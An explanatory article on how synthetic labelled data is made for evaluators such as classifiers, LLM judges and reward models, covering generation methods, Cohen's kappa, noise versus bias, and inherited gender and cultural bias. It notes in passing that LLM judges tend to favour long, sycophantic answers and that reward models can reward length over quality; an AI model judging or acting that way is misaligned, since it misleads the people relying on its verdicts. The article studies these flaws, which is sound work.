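# Synthetic labelled data for evaluators: expert verification and inherited bias

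## What is synthetic labelled data for an evaluator, and why is it made?

An evaluator is a model that scores, ranks or classifies text. Developers use evaluators to grade chatbot answers, catch abusive posts and guide the training of other models. An evaluator learns from labelled examples, which are pieces of text each paired with a label giving the verdict it should reach. People used to supply nearly all of these labels, but developers now increasingly use a large language model (LLM) to write the text, assign the label, or both. These examples are called synthetic labelled data, and the language model that writes them is called the generator.

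Using synthetic labelled data saves experts a lot of time. However, the evaluator can inherit the generator's biases and then apply them to everything it grades.

### Three kinds of evaluator

The simplest evaluator is a classifier, which sorts texts into fixed categories. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Each training example is a comment labelled "anti-immigrant" or "not anti-immigrant". An annotator decides whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively, and labels it "anti-immigrant" if both answers are yes.

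An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to assess outputs by describing them, scoring them or choosing between two answers. Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Eye of Judgement*, built such judges for Russian text as part of the POLLUX project. The judge receives an instruction, an answer to it, one criterion and the rules for scoring on that criterion. It returns a score, usually 0, 1 or 2, with a written justification. A training example here is therefore a scored answer, which consists of that input plus the score and justification the judge should produce.

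A reward model gives a response a number that reflects how much people would prefer it, and developers then train a chatbot to earn high numbers. The training examples themselves usually contain no such numbers. Each is a preference pair, meaning two responses to one prompt with a label that marks the better one. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, set out the standard bridge from pairs to numbers, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives the preferred response the score r(w) and the other response the score r(l), the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

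P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(w) − r(l)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores counts, so a reward model will learn whatever tends to separate preferred responses from rejected ones in its data, which may be length as easily as quality.

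An off-the-shelf model's cutoff between yes and no comes from its own training and rarely matches what a particular deployment needs. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* for training an evaluator instead of asking a large commercial model to grade text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on six yes-or-no criteria. It averaged 90.4 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that weights both classes equally, compared with 74.5 before fine-tuning and 78.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of three large models. The comparison somewhat favoured the small model, which had trained on data from the same sources as the test, while the large models had only a prompt. But such a judge is meant to apply one specific cutoff, and to learn it the judge needs labelled examples of text that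 meets the criterion and text that doesn't.

### Why expert labels are scarce

Experts on the POLLUX project produced 467,751 scores with justifications for its test set, spending about three minutes on each. This took 24,447 hours and cost $262,316. A training set of the same size would have cost as much again, and Martynov and colleagues worried that hiring the same experts would leak knowledge of the test into the training data, so they used models to make the training set. Three LLMs wrote instructions, 26,000 of which remained after filtering. Fifteen open models answered them, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored the answers.

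*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a "cold start" problem in content moderation. A detector needs labelled examples before it can detect anything, and human moderators cannot label fast enough to keep up with new slang and coded hate speech. A generator can write examples of a new threat on request, including kinds that rarely appear in real traffic.

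Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 to have crowdworkers label 5,000 comments and $28 to have OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label 25,974. At late-2025 rates, that is about 8 cents a comment for crowdworkers and a tenth of a cent for the model. Experts would presumably have cost more than crowdworkers. The saving depends on the model and on how much text it must process. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that a label from the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro costs roughly $0.36, assuming 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per example, which is not far from the £0.41 that three crowdworkers cost together. A label from a model run on the researchers' own machines would cost a quarter of a cent at most.

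### Gold labels, silver labels, and who wrote the text

A gold label is assigned or confirmed by a qualified human. A silver label comes from a model, or from the way someone constructed the example, without a human assigning or confirming it. Usage varies a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labels for online shopping data, reserves "gold" for labels that trusted domain experts have verified and adjudicated, and counts a consensus among several annotators as silver.

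Labels can come from the way the data is constructed. For example, one of the training sources in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) consists of computer programs with deliberately inserted bugs. The correct and broken versions of a program form a preference pair, so nobody has to judge which is better. However, if an inserted "bug" changes nothing, the label is wrong. The dataset's makers also removed comments that pointed to the errors, because a model could otherwise have learned to spot the comments and ignore the code.

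A text and its label can come from different sources. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled comments by real people. In the POLLUX test set, models wrote the answers and experts scored them, while in the training set models did both. Models are used for both tasks on a large scale. In the work that Kath and colleagues survey, one group had three LLMs vote on 48,330 labels for media bias, and another had GPT-3 write 274,000 toxic and harmless statements.

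An expert who repairs a dataset by correcting its labels leaves the text unchanged. If the generated insults don't resemble what people post, the evaluator will learn from the wrong examples even if every label is correct.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Noise is error without a lean, such as the slips of a tired annotator who errs about as often one way as the other. Bias is error that leans in one direction or falls on one group. Frankel and colleagues derive a formula that shows why the difference matters so much for synthetic data. When an evaluator trains on N model-labelled examples and nothing else, the expected squared error of a training step, compared with the step that unlimited human labels would give, is

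B² + σ²/N

B is the bias, the average difference between how the model's labels shift the evaluator and how human labels would shift it. σ² measures how much the shift from the model's labels varies from example to example. Suppose, for illustration, that B = 0.1 and σ = 1. With 200 examples, the error is 0.01 from bias plus 0.005 from noise. With 10,000 examples, the noise has shrunk to 0.0001 but the bias still contributes 0.01, or 99% of the remaining error. More data reinforces bias in the sense that the evaluator learns it more consistently, even though the bias itself doesn't grow.

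The same reasoning applies to human labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that if stressful working conditions shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, collecting more ratings will not cancel the shift. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not yet shown that it happens.

An annotator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether its errors are random or systematic. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug study with 10,000 patients in which an AI annotator reads the records for side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of the statistical model. An annotator that flipped 15% of labels at random produced an estimate of 0.62. Another was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects among treated patients and almost none among untreated patients, and it produced an estimate of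 0.37. An annotator with nearly the same accuracy but the opposite bias produced an estimate of 1.43.

The 0.62 shows that random noise does some harm too. Randomly flipped labels shrink the measured difference between the two groups, and adding more patients would not restore it. Random flips affect a classifier less than an estimate of an effect, because if 15% of labels flip at random, the most likely label for any given text stays the same.

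The harm from labelling errors also depends on which pairs they affect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on preference pairs after swapping some of the labels. Randomly swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, 23% of the smaller reward model's preferences flipped when the swaps were in the clearest pairs, compared with 40% when they were in the closest calls. A labelling model probably makes most of its mistakes on close calls, so random swaps are likely to understate the damage from real silver labels.

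### Where bias can enter

Suppose a company wants an evaluator that flags flattery, meaning chatbot answers that praise users or agree with them more than the facts support. Experts read 200 real answers and label each one as flattering or not. These labelled answers are called the seed set. A generator uses them to produce 10,000 examples, for instance by rewriting or imitating the originals, and the company trains a classifier on the result. Bias can enter through the text, the labels, the selection of examples or the test set.

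Generated text differs in style from human writing. Martynov and colleagues found their synthetic instructions and justifications longer and less original than those written by experts. Kath and colleagues report that some generators refuse to write certain kinds of abuse, so the data lacks examples of them. In the flattery case, the generator might write only gushing praise, leaving the evaluator without examples of subtler flattery, such as a chatbot dropping a valid objection.

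Labels can be biased even when the text is genuine. All four model set-ups that Hakimi and colleagues tried found hostility in comments about border control more often than human annotators did, by 45 to 63 percentage points, probably because border vocabulary tends to come with a negative tone, whatever the writer's position. DeepSeek-R1, scoring for POLLUX, tended towards the middle score of 1. Asking a model to label flattery is especially problematic because LLM judges often favour long and sycophantic answers, as Frankel and colleagues note from earlier work. Experts may have a similar bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of human preference data in which people tended to favour responses that matched the user's views.

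Selection is easier to overlook because discarding doubtful examples looks like good practice. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* has an LLM evaluate every preference pair and discards those where the LLM's preference contradicts the existing label. This removes mistaken labels, but it also removes correct labels on pairs that the LLM gets wrong, which are the pairs an evaluator could learn the most from. Applied to the flattery data, such a filter could delete the subtle cases and keep the obvious ones.

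If the company holds back 1,000 of its 10,000 examples for testing, the test set will have the same faults as the training data, and the score will come out too high. *Auto-Features* (2026) had a similar problem on a related task, recognising car features in adverts. An LLM had supplied about 65% of the labels in the main test sets, so scores there partly measured agreement with that LLM. A separate test avoided this by using 210 adverts with only human labels. On that test, a model trained on the LLM's labels scored 55.2 on F1, which combines missed features and false alarms into one figure out of 100, and the LLM's own labels scored 70.2. Even these scores were inexact, because roughly a third of the trained model's disagreements with the human labels came from errors in the human labels.

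### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To find out how far a model's labels can stand in for an expert's, researchers have both label the same items and compare the results. The percentage of items on which they agree, the obvious measure, overstates how well the model does when one label is rare. Suppose an expert and a model each read 100 answers and flag 10 as flattery, but only 5 answers are flagged by both. They agree on 90% of the answers, even though the model missed half of the ones the expert flagged.

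| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Expert does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 answers, which sounds good. But two people who each flagged 10% of the answers blindly would both flag 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so chance alone yields 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the pair actually fills:

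kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A model that never flagged anything would also agree with this expert 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

Correcting for chance can reverse a comparison between two agreement rates. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, a domain expert relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's verdicts and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them. That is slightly less than in the flattery example, but kappa was higher, at 0.73, because the two labels were more evenly balanced and chance alone would produce only about 57% agreement.

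Kappa does not measure bias, though. If another model flagged all 10 of the answers the expert flagged and 5 more, agreement would rise to 95% and kappa to 0.77, but every error would be a false alarm. The model in the table has a worse kappa but no overall tendency to flag too many or too few answers, since it misses 5 and wrongly flags 5. Seeing the direction of the errors requires the four cells of the table.

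## How do a few expert labels become thousands of training examples?

Experts have labelled 200 real answers for the flattery evaluator, and the company wants 10,000 examples. One of the labelled answers illustrates how it gets them. A user plans to open a café for £90,000, expects a profit of £10,000 a month, and tells the chatbot it will pay for itself in three months. The chatbot replies, "You've clearly thought this through. Three months is a realistic target." The user's own figures give nine months, so the experts labelled the answer as flattery.

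Developers have five main ways to turn labelled answers like this one into a large dataset, and they often combine them. Each method assigns labels to new examples differently, so each tends to produce different errors.

### Ask for an example of a given label

The simplest method chooses the label before the text is generated. The developer shows the generator the café answer, asks for another flattering answer (or an honest one), and records the kind requested as the label. The label is wrong whenever the generator produces a different kind of answer. For example, when asked for flattery, it might praise a plan that deserves the praise, and the dataset would still record the answer as flattery.

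Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, built the whole training set for an LLM judge from 50 scoring rubrics they wrote. Each rubric described a criterion and what an answer must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 read four rubrics at a time and generated new ones until there were 1,000. For each rubric it wrote 20 instructions, and for each instruction five answers, one aimed at each score, with an explanation of why the answer deserved that score. This produced 100,000 scored answers without a person scoring any of them.

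A model asked to write a low-scoring answer may just write a shorter one, and a judge trained on such answers could learn to score length. Kim and colleagues therefore told GPT-4 how many sentences to write. They also told it not to repeat the rubric's keywords, and generated the same number of answers for every score.

Kim and colleagues checked whether such answers earn their intended scores by having GPT-4 grade a test set made by the same procedure. GPT-4's grades correlated with the intended scores at 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. When GPT-4 graded other models' answers repeatedly, its grades correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.95, so inconsistent grading alone doesn't explain the 0.74. Either many answers didn't merit their intended scores, or GPT-4 applies a rubric differently when it writes than when it grades.

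The finished judge, Prometheus 13B, matched the intended scores better than GPT-4 did, with a correlation of 0.86. On three benchmarks of ordinary chatbot answers, its correlation with GPT-4's grades was only about 0.47. One explanation is that it learned what GPT-4's writing looks like when GPT-4 aims for a 2 or a 4, which doesn't help with answers that weren't written to get a particular score. Kim and colleagues instead suspect that the drop occurred because the benchmarks' instructions are much shorter than those in the training data. Prometheus's correlation with human scores was 0.897 on 45 examples without maths or code, slightly above GPT-4's. On FLASK, a set of 2,000 chatbot answers, its correlation with human scores was 0.449, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4.

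Scored answers can also be turned into preference pairs with almost no new text. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) paired the five answers to each instruction in all ten possible ways and labelled the one with the higher intended score as better, which produced 200,000 pairs. Four of the ten pairs have intended scores only one point apart. If the quality of either answer in such a pair is one point off its intended score, the pair can be a tie, and if both are off by a point towards each other, the label is backwards.

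The new judge raised the correlation with human scores on FLASK to 0.555. Part of the gain came from a better base model. Its base model, Mixtral, had a correlation of 0.420 before any training as a judge, compared with 0.263 for the first Prometheus's base model. Training Mixtral on the synthetic pairs alone raised its average agreement with human choices between answers from 74.6% to only 75.4% across three benchmarks. The much smaller Mistral 7B gained more from the same training, rising from 64.1% to 72.6%. Mixtral reached 79.2% only when the developers merged two copies, one trained on the scores and one on the pairs.

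### Damage a good answer

Another approach is to take an answer that is presumably good, spoil it, and label the spoiled version as worse. In the café case, the developer would start from an honest reply, such as "By your figures it will take nine months." A script would change "nine" to "three", and the two versions would form a preference pair, like the computer programs with and without inserted bugs.

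*BabelJudge* (2026), a test of LLM judges in several languages, builds its labels this way and states that they are valid only if the change strictly lowers the quality of the answer. This condition fails if the change does no harm, as when an inserted bug has no effect, or if the original was faulty and the change repairs it. For example, if a program that corrupts numbers ran on the flattering café answer by mistake, it could change "three months" to "nine months", and the dataset would then label the correct answer as the worse one.

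*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measures how often attempts to damage an answer deliberately fail. The researchers took answers by OpenAI's o3 model and reversed cause and effect, left out something crucial, swapped one name for another or reversed an operation. In a manual check of 96 damaged answers, annotators judged that the damage had worked in 92.2% of cases. They marked 3.1% as borderline and 1.6% as failures, and lacked the expertise to judge another 3.1%. They checked only whether the damage had worked, and the researchers assumed that the original o3 answers were good.

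Wu's reward models could tolerate far more than a few per cent of random errors. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for the smaller model, and swapping 33% did so for the larger one. But failed attempts to damage an answer are probably not random. They should be most common where an answer contains nothing plainly right or wrong, as with a poem, and the evaluator's training labels would be less reliable there than the overall error rate suggests.

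Instead of a program, a language model can supply the worse answer. The obvious way is to ask for a bad answer. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, found a better one, which is to change the question:

1. A language model answers a real user's question.
2. The model writes a new question that is closely related to the original but asks for something different.
3. The model answers the new question as well as it can.
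4. The dataset pairs both answers with the original question and labels the first as better.

For the café, the altered question might be how to attract customers in the first three months. A good reply to that would be fluent and sensible but wouldn't address the user's claim about breaking even. After one round of training, judges that learned from such pairs scored 83.8 on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, compared with 80.7 for judges that learned from deliberately bad answers. This is likely because a judge can spot a deliberately bad answer without considering the question.

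Wang and colleagues applied this to 20,582 reasoning questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, without using any human preference labels. The judge in training, which started as Llama 3 70B, assessed each pair 15 times and explained its verdicts. If any verdict matched the constructed label, they added one matching verdict and its explanation to the training set. Otherwise, they discarded the pair. A different model, Mixtral, wrote the verdicts for the first round, and each improved judge then wrote those for the next round.

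Over five rounds, the RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 88.3. The same model trained on about 10,000 human-labelled pairs reached 85.6 in one round and 87.0 after several, so the synthetic pairs worked at least as well as the human ones. The gains were uneven. The score on hard chat questions rose from 58.9 to 84.2, but the score on reasoning, the category that supplied all the training questions, rose only from 78.5 to 81.0. Agreement with human judges on MT-Bench, another set of chatbot answers, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

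The 15 attempts offer less protection against wrong labels than they seem to. A competent judge will usually disagree with a wrong label, but a single agreement is enough to keep the pair. Suppose the judge sides with a wrong label one time in ten, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 15 agrees is

1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 0.79

So about four in five of these mislabelled pairs would survive, each with a written argument for the wrong verdict.

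Another limitation of the altered-question method is that it only trains a judge to notice when an answer misses the question. A flattering answer usually addresses the question, so the company would do better to train the flattery evaluator on answers that have been made less honest.

### Change one feature of a text

A generator can also create a counterfactual pair by rewriting a text so that only one feature changes. For example, it could change the café answer to "You've clearly thought this through, though by your figures it will take nine months." This keeps the compliment and the friendly tone but removes the false agreement, so the label changes from flattery to honest. The generator can also do the reverse, deleting the compliment and leaving "Three months is a realistic target". The label stays flattery because the answer still tells the user something false that the user wants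 to hear. From the two rewrites together, an evaluator can learn to base the label on the false agreement rather than the compliment.

The label here combines the expert's original verdict with an assumption about how the rewrite changed it. Generators often change more than the developer requested. If every honest version gains the word "though" and runs a few words longer, the evaluator can learn to judge honesty by those features. A rewrite can also change too little. "Three months is ambitious but achievable" sounds more critical than the original but is still wrong, and it would still be labelled honest in the dataset.

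Deliberate contrasts can also supply labels for other tasks. *CASTLE* (2026), a method for training search engines that have no users yet, gives the generator pairs of contrasting listings from the platform. The generator writes search queries from these pairs, and the contrast determines which listing counts as relevant. Zangooei and colleagues also trained their small judges on counterfactual pairs.

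### Label text that already exists

The methods so far all produce new text. A company with plenty of unlabelled chatbot answers can use those real answers and have a model add only the labels. For each new answer, a search finds the most similar of the 200 expert-labelled answers, and the model uses these and their labels as examples when it labels the new one. If the new answer is about a bakery loan, the examples would probably include the café answer.

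Even a couple of examples can help a lot. In *JurEE not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024), GPT-3.5 sorted messages to a bank's chatbot into six categories. Its F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.54 with only a description of the categories and 0.67 with two labelled examples per category.

Because the text is real, the evaluator trains on the kind of answers it will later judge. The weak point is the labelling model, which repeats its errors on similar text, as with the border-control comments in Hakimi and colleagues' study. The examples can also mislead it. The café and bakery answers are similar in topic, and a model that relies on that similarity might label an accurate bakery answer as flattery.

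In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) had GPT-4o write 52 short programs to score answers, instead of scoring the answers itself. The programs used criteria such as readability, overlap with the question or the number of headings. A statistical method combined their scores for each answer, giving more weight to programs it estimated to be more reliable. For a dataset of about 60,000 pairs, this cost 5 cents, compared with an estimated $184 for having GPT-4o label each pair.

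The programs' cheaper labels were considerably worse than GPT-4's. A small reward model trained on them scored 75.0 on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions and 59.5 on reasoning, against 91.9 and 82.3 for one trained on GPT-4's labels. Neither set of labels taught the model anything useful about the hard chat questions, where a coin flip would score about 50. Huang and colleagues stress that the programs won there, but the scores were 40.6 and 38.4. An advantage of the programs is that anyone can read them and see what they reward. For example, a program that checks for flattery by counting words of praise would flag "What a brilliant plan!" but not "Three months is a realistic target."

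### Grow a dataset from seeds in a loop

Prometheus started from rubrics and Self-Taught Evaluators from unlabelled questions. Nasrabadi's JurEE, a safety classifier for a bank's chatbot, is closer to what the flattery company has in mind, because it starts from real messages that the bank's own experts had labelled, along with published datasets. The classifier's categories include ordinary banking questions, complaints, attacks on the system and messages from vulnerable customers. The pipeline runs roughly as follows:

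1. A generator sees a random handful of labelled examples and reformulates them for a different kind of customer, varying such things as education, spelling and mood.
2. It rewrites some messages so that the label changes, for instance turning a harmless banking question into an attack.
3. A language model reads each new message without its label and predicts one. The message stays only if the prediction matches the label it already has.
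4. Software converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and measures how far it lies from the seeds. People investigate or discard the ones that are far away.
5. A classifier trained on verified data scores the new messages, and people review those it is unsure about. Then the loop starts again.

Nasrabadi also used several generators, including uncensored ones, because the usual models refused to write some of the unsafe messages.

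In this method, each generated example inherits its seed's label, and a model's predicted label serves as a check. Errors can build up gradually. Starting from the café answer, the generator might write a version for an anxious student, then a version of that with more hedging, until the chatbot no longer agrees with anything false but its answer is still labelled flattery. The predicted labels in step 3 should catch many such cases, but they will miss those where the predicting model makes the same mistake as the generator, which is quite likely if they are the same model. The distance filter can also discard useful examples, because a message far from every seed may be nonsense or may be a kind of flattery missing from the experts' 200 answers.

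The final classifier, trained on 41,308 examples, had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o. The comparison favours the classifier, because the 2,175 test examples came from the same effort as its training data and had the same mix of labels, whereas GPT-4o had only a description of the categories. Performance improved most between 1,000 and 10,000 training examples, which suggests that expansion is worthwhile, but Nasrabadi varied the total amount of data, not the synthetic share. People were also meant to have looked at almost every synthetic example by the end, so the 0.92 is little evidence of how well the loop would work without human review.

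### FARE: several methods at a much larger scale

By late 2025 developers were combining these methods in datasets far larger than the early ones. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.5 million training examples for FARE, a pair of evaluators from Salesforce. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets labelled by people or strong models. The rest was new synthetic data, added because the existing datasets had too little on reasoning and on checking whether an answer is correct.

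Xu and colleagues made some of the new data by having a program insert errors into correct tool calls, the short pieces of text in a fixed format that a chatbot sends to an outside tool such as a calendar. They worked from a list of common mistakes, such as a missing argument, an input of the wrong type or broken formatting. The resulting labels are about as safe as labels by construction get, because tool calls, unlike flattery, have a specification, and a call that lacks a required argument violates it.

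For questions with a known answer, they had twelve generators from six model families write up to 20 responses to each question, with varied prompts and settings. They marked each response right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer, then matched right responses with wrong ones to make preference pairs. *J1* (2025) had already done this on a smaller scale, combining 5,000 maths problems with 17,000 pairs from Wang and colleagues' altered-question method. The mistakes are ones that models actually make, a clear advantage over planted errors. However, the label covers only the final answer, so a response that reaches it through faulty reasoning counts as right.

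The café question also has a known answer, nine months. The company could sample 20 replies and separate those that say nine from those that accept three. But a reply that says six months would be grouped with the wrong answers even though it isn't flattery. Most flattery also concerns essays, poems and opinions, which have no known answer to check a reply against.

Training resembled that of Self-Taught Evaluators. The model judged each example four times, and the example was kept if at least one judgment matched its label. Under the same assumption as before, a wrong label that the judge accepts one time in ten has a 34% chance of surviving, compared with 79% for 15 attempts. Fewer attempts also lose more hard examples. If the judge gets a correctly labelled pair right only one time in five, the pair has a 59% chance of being kept with four attempts, compared with 96% with 15.

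The larger evaluator, FARE-20B, started from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B. The table compares the two with GPT-5, the strongest model in the study on most of these tests. On JudgeBench, ReasoningJudgeBench and When2Call, an evaluator has to pick the right response with the responses shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25.

| Benchmark | Task | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
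| JudgeBench | Pick the correct response to a reasoning problem | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | The same, with more varied reasoning | 50.5 | 57.1 | 79.6 |
| RM-Bench | Spot subtle errors despite differences in style | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| When2Call | Pick the right decision about using a tool | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| ProcessBench | Find the wrong step in a maths solution | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
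| VerifyBench-Hard | Check an answer against a reference | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |

FARE-20B improved on its starting model on every benchmark, but its two largest gains, in finding wrong steps and on When2Call, are weak evidence that the synthetic data helped. The training examples for finding wrong steps all came from existing datasets. For When2Call, the training data included preference pairs released by the benchmark's makers. Xu and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the evaluator was still trained on the same kind of problem. The two reasoning benchmarks, where it gained 4.9 and 6.5 points, are probably the clearest test of the sampled and graded responses.

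Xu and colleagues criticise Self-Taught Evaluators for drawing all its answers from one fixed generator, which exposes the judge to little writing from other models. The criticism is plausible and is the reason for using twelve generators. The evidence they cite compares whole training recipes that also differ in the amount of data, so it doesn't show how much the variety of generators contributes.

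### Why generated examples cluster on typical cases

A language model writes by choosing likely continuations, so a request for a flattering answer tends to produce the most common sort of flattery. The next request tends to produce it again, because the generator has no record of what it wrote before. Seeds narrow the range further if the generator stays close to them. Filters then remove examples that lie far from the seeds or are hard for a model to classify. Nasrabadi lists the difficulty of generating atypical text among the limitations of the JurEE pipeline.

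In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) had open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters write their own versions of human-written datasets, then removed near-duplicates. To match the number of examples in the human dataset, they often needed to generate 3 to 25 times as much text.

The remaining data was also easier. Lago and colleagues trained classifiers on it and tracked how much probability each classifier gave to the right label as training went on. An example is easy if that probability stays high throughout. For sentiment and emotion, most of the synthetic datasets were easier than the human ones, and the emotion data from the largest model contained no hard examples. They tried four kinds of prompt, including an explicit request for ambiguous examples, and found no consistent effect on difficulty.

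Classifiers trained on the synthetic sentiment data correctly graded 38% to 43% of human-written test examples on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, compared with 58% for classifiers trained on human data. Some of that gap may come from wrong labels, since the generators wrote each text to fit a label. Today's largest models might also do better than the ones in the study. But the easiness of the synthetic examples seems to be part of the problem too, although the easiest third of the human data was still enough to train a good classifier, which was generally not true of the easiest third of the synthetic data.

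Suppose that quiet flattery, such as dropping a valid objection, makes up 30% of real flattery but only 2% of the flattery the generator writes. Then 5,000 generated examples of flattery would contain 100 quiet ones, while 5,000 real examples would contain 1,500. Generating ten times as many examples would raise the number of quiet ones to 1,000, but these would still be only 2% of the flattery in the flattery evaluator's training data. The company could ask the generator for quiet flattery specifically, but only after someone notices that the data has too little of it.

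## What happens when the generator's own bias goes unchecked?

A generator makes many choices that its prompt doesn't specify. When the flattery company requests a flattering answer, the generator also has to invent the user being flattered, and it might mostly choose confident men with business plans. If the users in its examples of honest answers are mostly students who want help with essays, the evaluator can learn to flag business plans instead of flattery.

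Researchers know a fair amount about how such biases affect models that write or classify text in general, but much less about how they affect evaluators.

### Training a model on its own biographies

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, introduced the term "bias inheritance" for the passing of a generator's bias to a model trained on its output. They took human-written examples, swapped some of them for text that a language model had written, and trained that same model on the mixture. Then they checked whether it treated groups of people differently. They call the generated share of the training data the bias ratio:

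bias ratio = generated examples / all training examples

The ratio was set to 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50%. Despite its name, it measures only the share of the data that a model wrote, not how biased that text is.

The gender training set contained 3,600 biographies, and the model had to name each person's profession. The real biographies covered six professions, including nurse and software engineer, with equal numbers of men and women. The culture training set contained 2,833 examples based on international opinion surveys, covering Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures.

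Six types of prompt brought a person's group into the generated text. For biographies, they looked like this:

| | One person ("contextual") | Two people compared ("contrastive") |
|---|---|---|
| One trait stated | A female professor | A woman and a man who are professors at the same university |
| Several traits stated | A 40-year-old male professor influenced by Portuguese culture | Two software engineers, one a woman of 20 with an Arabic cultural background, the other a man of 40 with a Chinese one |
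| Traits implied by a name | A person called João | Two nurses at the same hospital, called María and Wei |

The prompts in the right-hand column asked for a biography of "the outstanding one", so the model had to choose. A seventh prompt, called neutral, asked for a 100-word biography of, say, a nurse and gave no hint about who the nurse was.

After training on the mixtures, the main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, named men's professions more accurately and women's less accurately, whatever the type of prompt and however small the generated share. Accuracy for women fell most on prompts that compared two people. The trained model also recommended higher salaries for both sexes than before, but the increase was usually larger for men. When it chose among eight named candidates with similar qualifications, it picked Spanish names more often than before, especially men's, and Arabic names less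 often.

The results for culture were more mixed. Li, Chen and colleagues tested the models on 16 public datasets with 16,980 texts in total. On tasks they considered only indirectly related to bias, such as detecting spam, vulgarity and hate speech, the models generally improved when 10% or 20% of the training data was generated. On directly related tasks, such as detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults, performance dropped even at low proportions of generated data and kept dropping as the proportion rose. The division between the two groups is loose, though, because the "indirect" group includes one dataset built to identify misogyny and another about hatred of immigrants and women.

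Repeating the process made the bias worse. Over several rounds, each with fresh real biographies and at least half as much generated text, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women. Eventually the model also became less accurate on men's biographies.

The direction of the bias varied by model. With GPT-4o-mini and a much larger set of 89,600 biographies, half of them generated, men's recommended salaries fell and women's rose, and the model recommended fewer men for jobs. Four Qwen models behaved like Llama, and the larger ones generally had wider salary gaps. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model behaved like GPT-4o-mini. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that training for fairness may have made GPT-4o-mini favour women. Whatever the cause, a developer can't correct for inherited bias by assuming it follows the familiar stereotype.

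### The prompt that asked for no bias

Six of the seven prompts deliberately put a group into the request, which a company building an evaluator would have no reason to do. It would choose a label and ask for a matching text, as the neutral prompt does with a profession. The neutral results are therefore the best guide to what happens when a developer doesn't think about bias.

Bias appeared even with neutral prompts. In the hiring task, the neutral prompt produced larger disparities than any of the six prompts that mentioned or implied a group. The experiment with repeated rounds also used neutral text, so the pay gap there grew even though the model had only been asked for biographies of nurses, dentists and so on.

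In the neutral biographies, Llama wrote about women more often than men in every profession except architecture. Someone who checked the data by counting men and women would have expected the trained model to do better on women. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the uneven counts, but the simplest version of that explanation predicts a change in the opposite direction. The harm may instead come from how the generated biographies describe people or how they differ from real ones. In a plot of the model's internal representations, generated and real texts mostly formed separate clusters.

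Li, Chen and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They put a warning in front of each generated text that it might contain bias. This helped most with naming professions.
- They replaced words that revealed a person's group with a placeholder. This worked best when only 5% of the data was generated, and was generally the weakest remedy for gender bias.
- They changed the training objective to pull the model's average representations of generated and real text together. This helped most with hiring and salaries.

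None of the three helped much on the directly related culture tasks when the prompt had simply assigned the model a cultural background. A developer who doesn't know which bias the data contains would have little basis for choosing among them.

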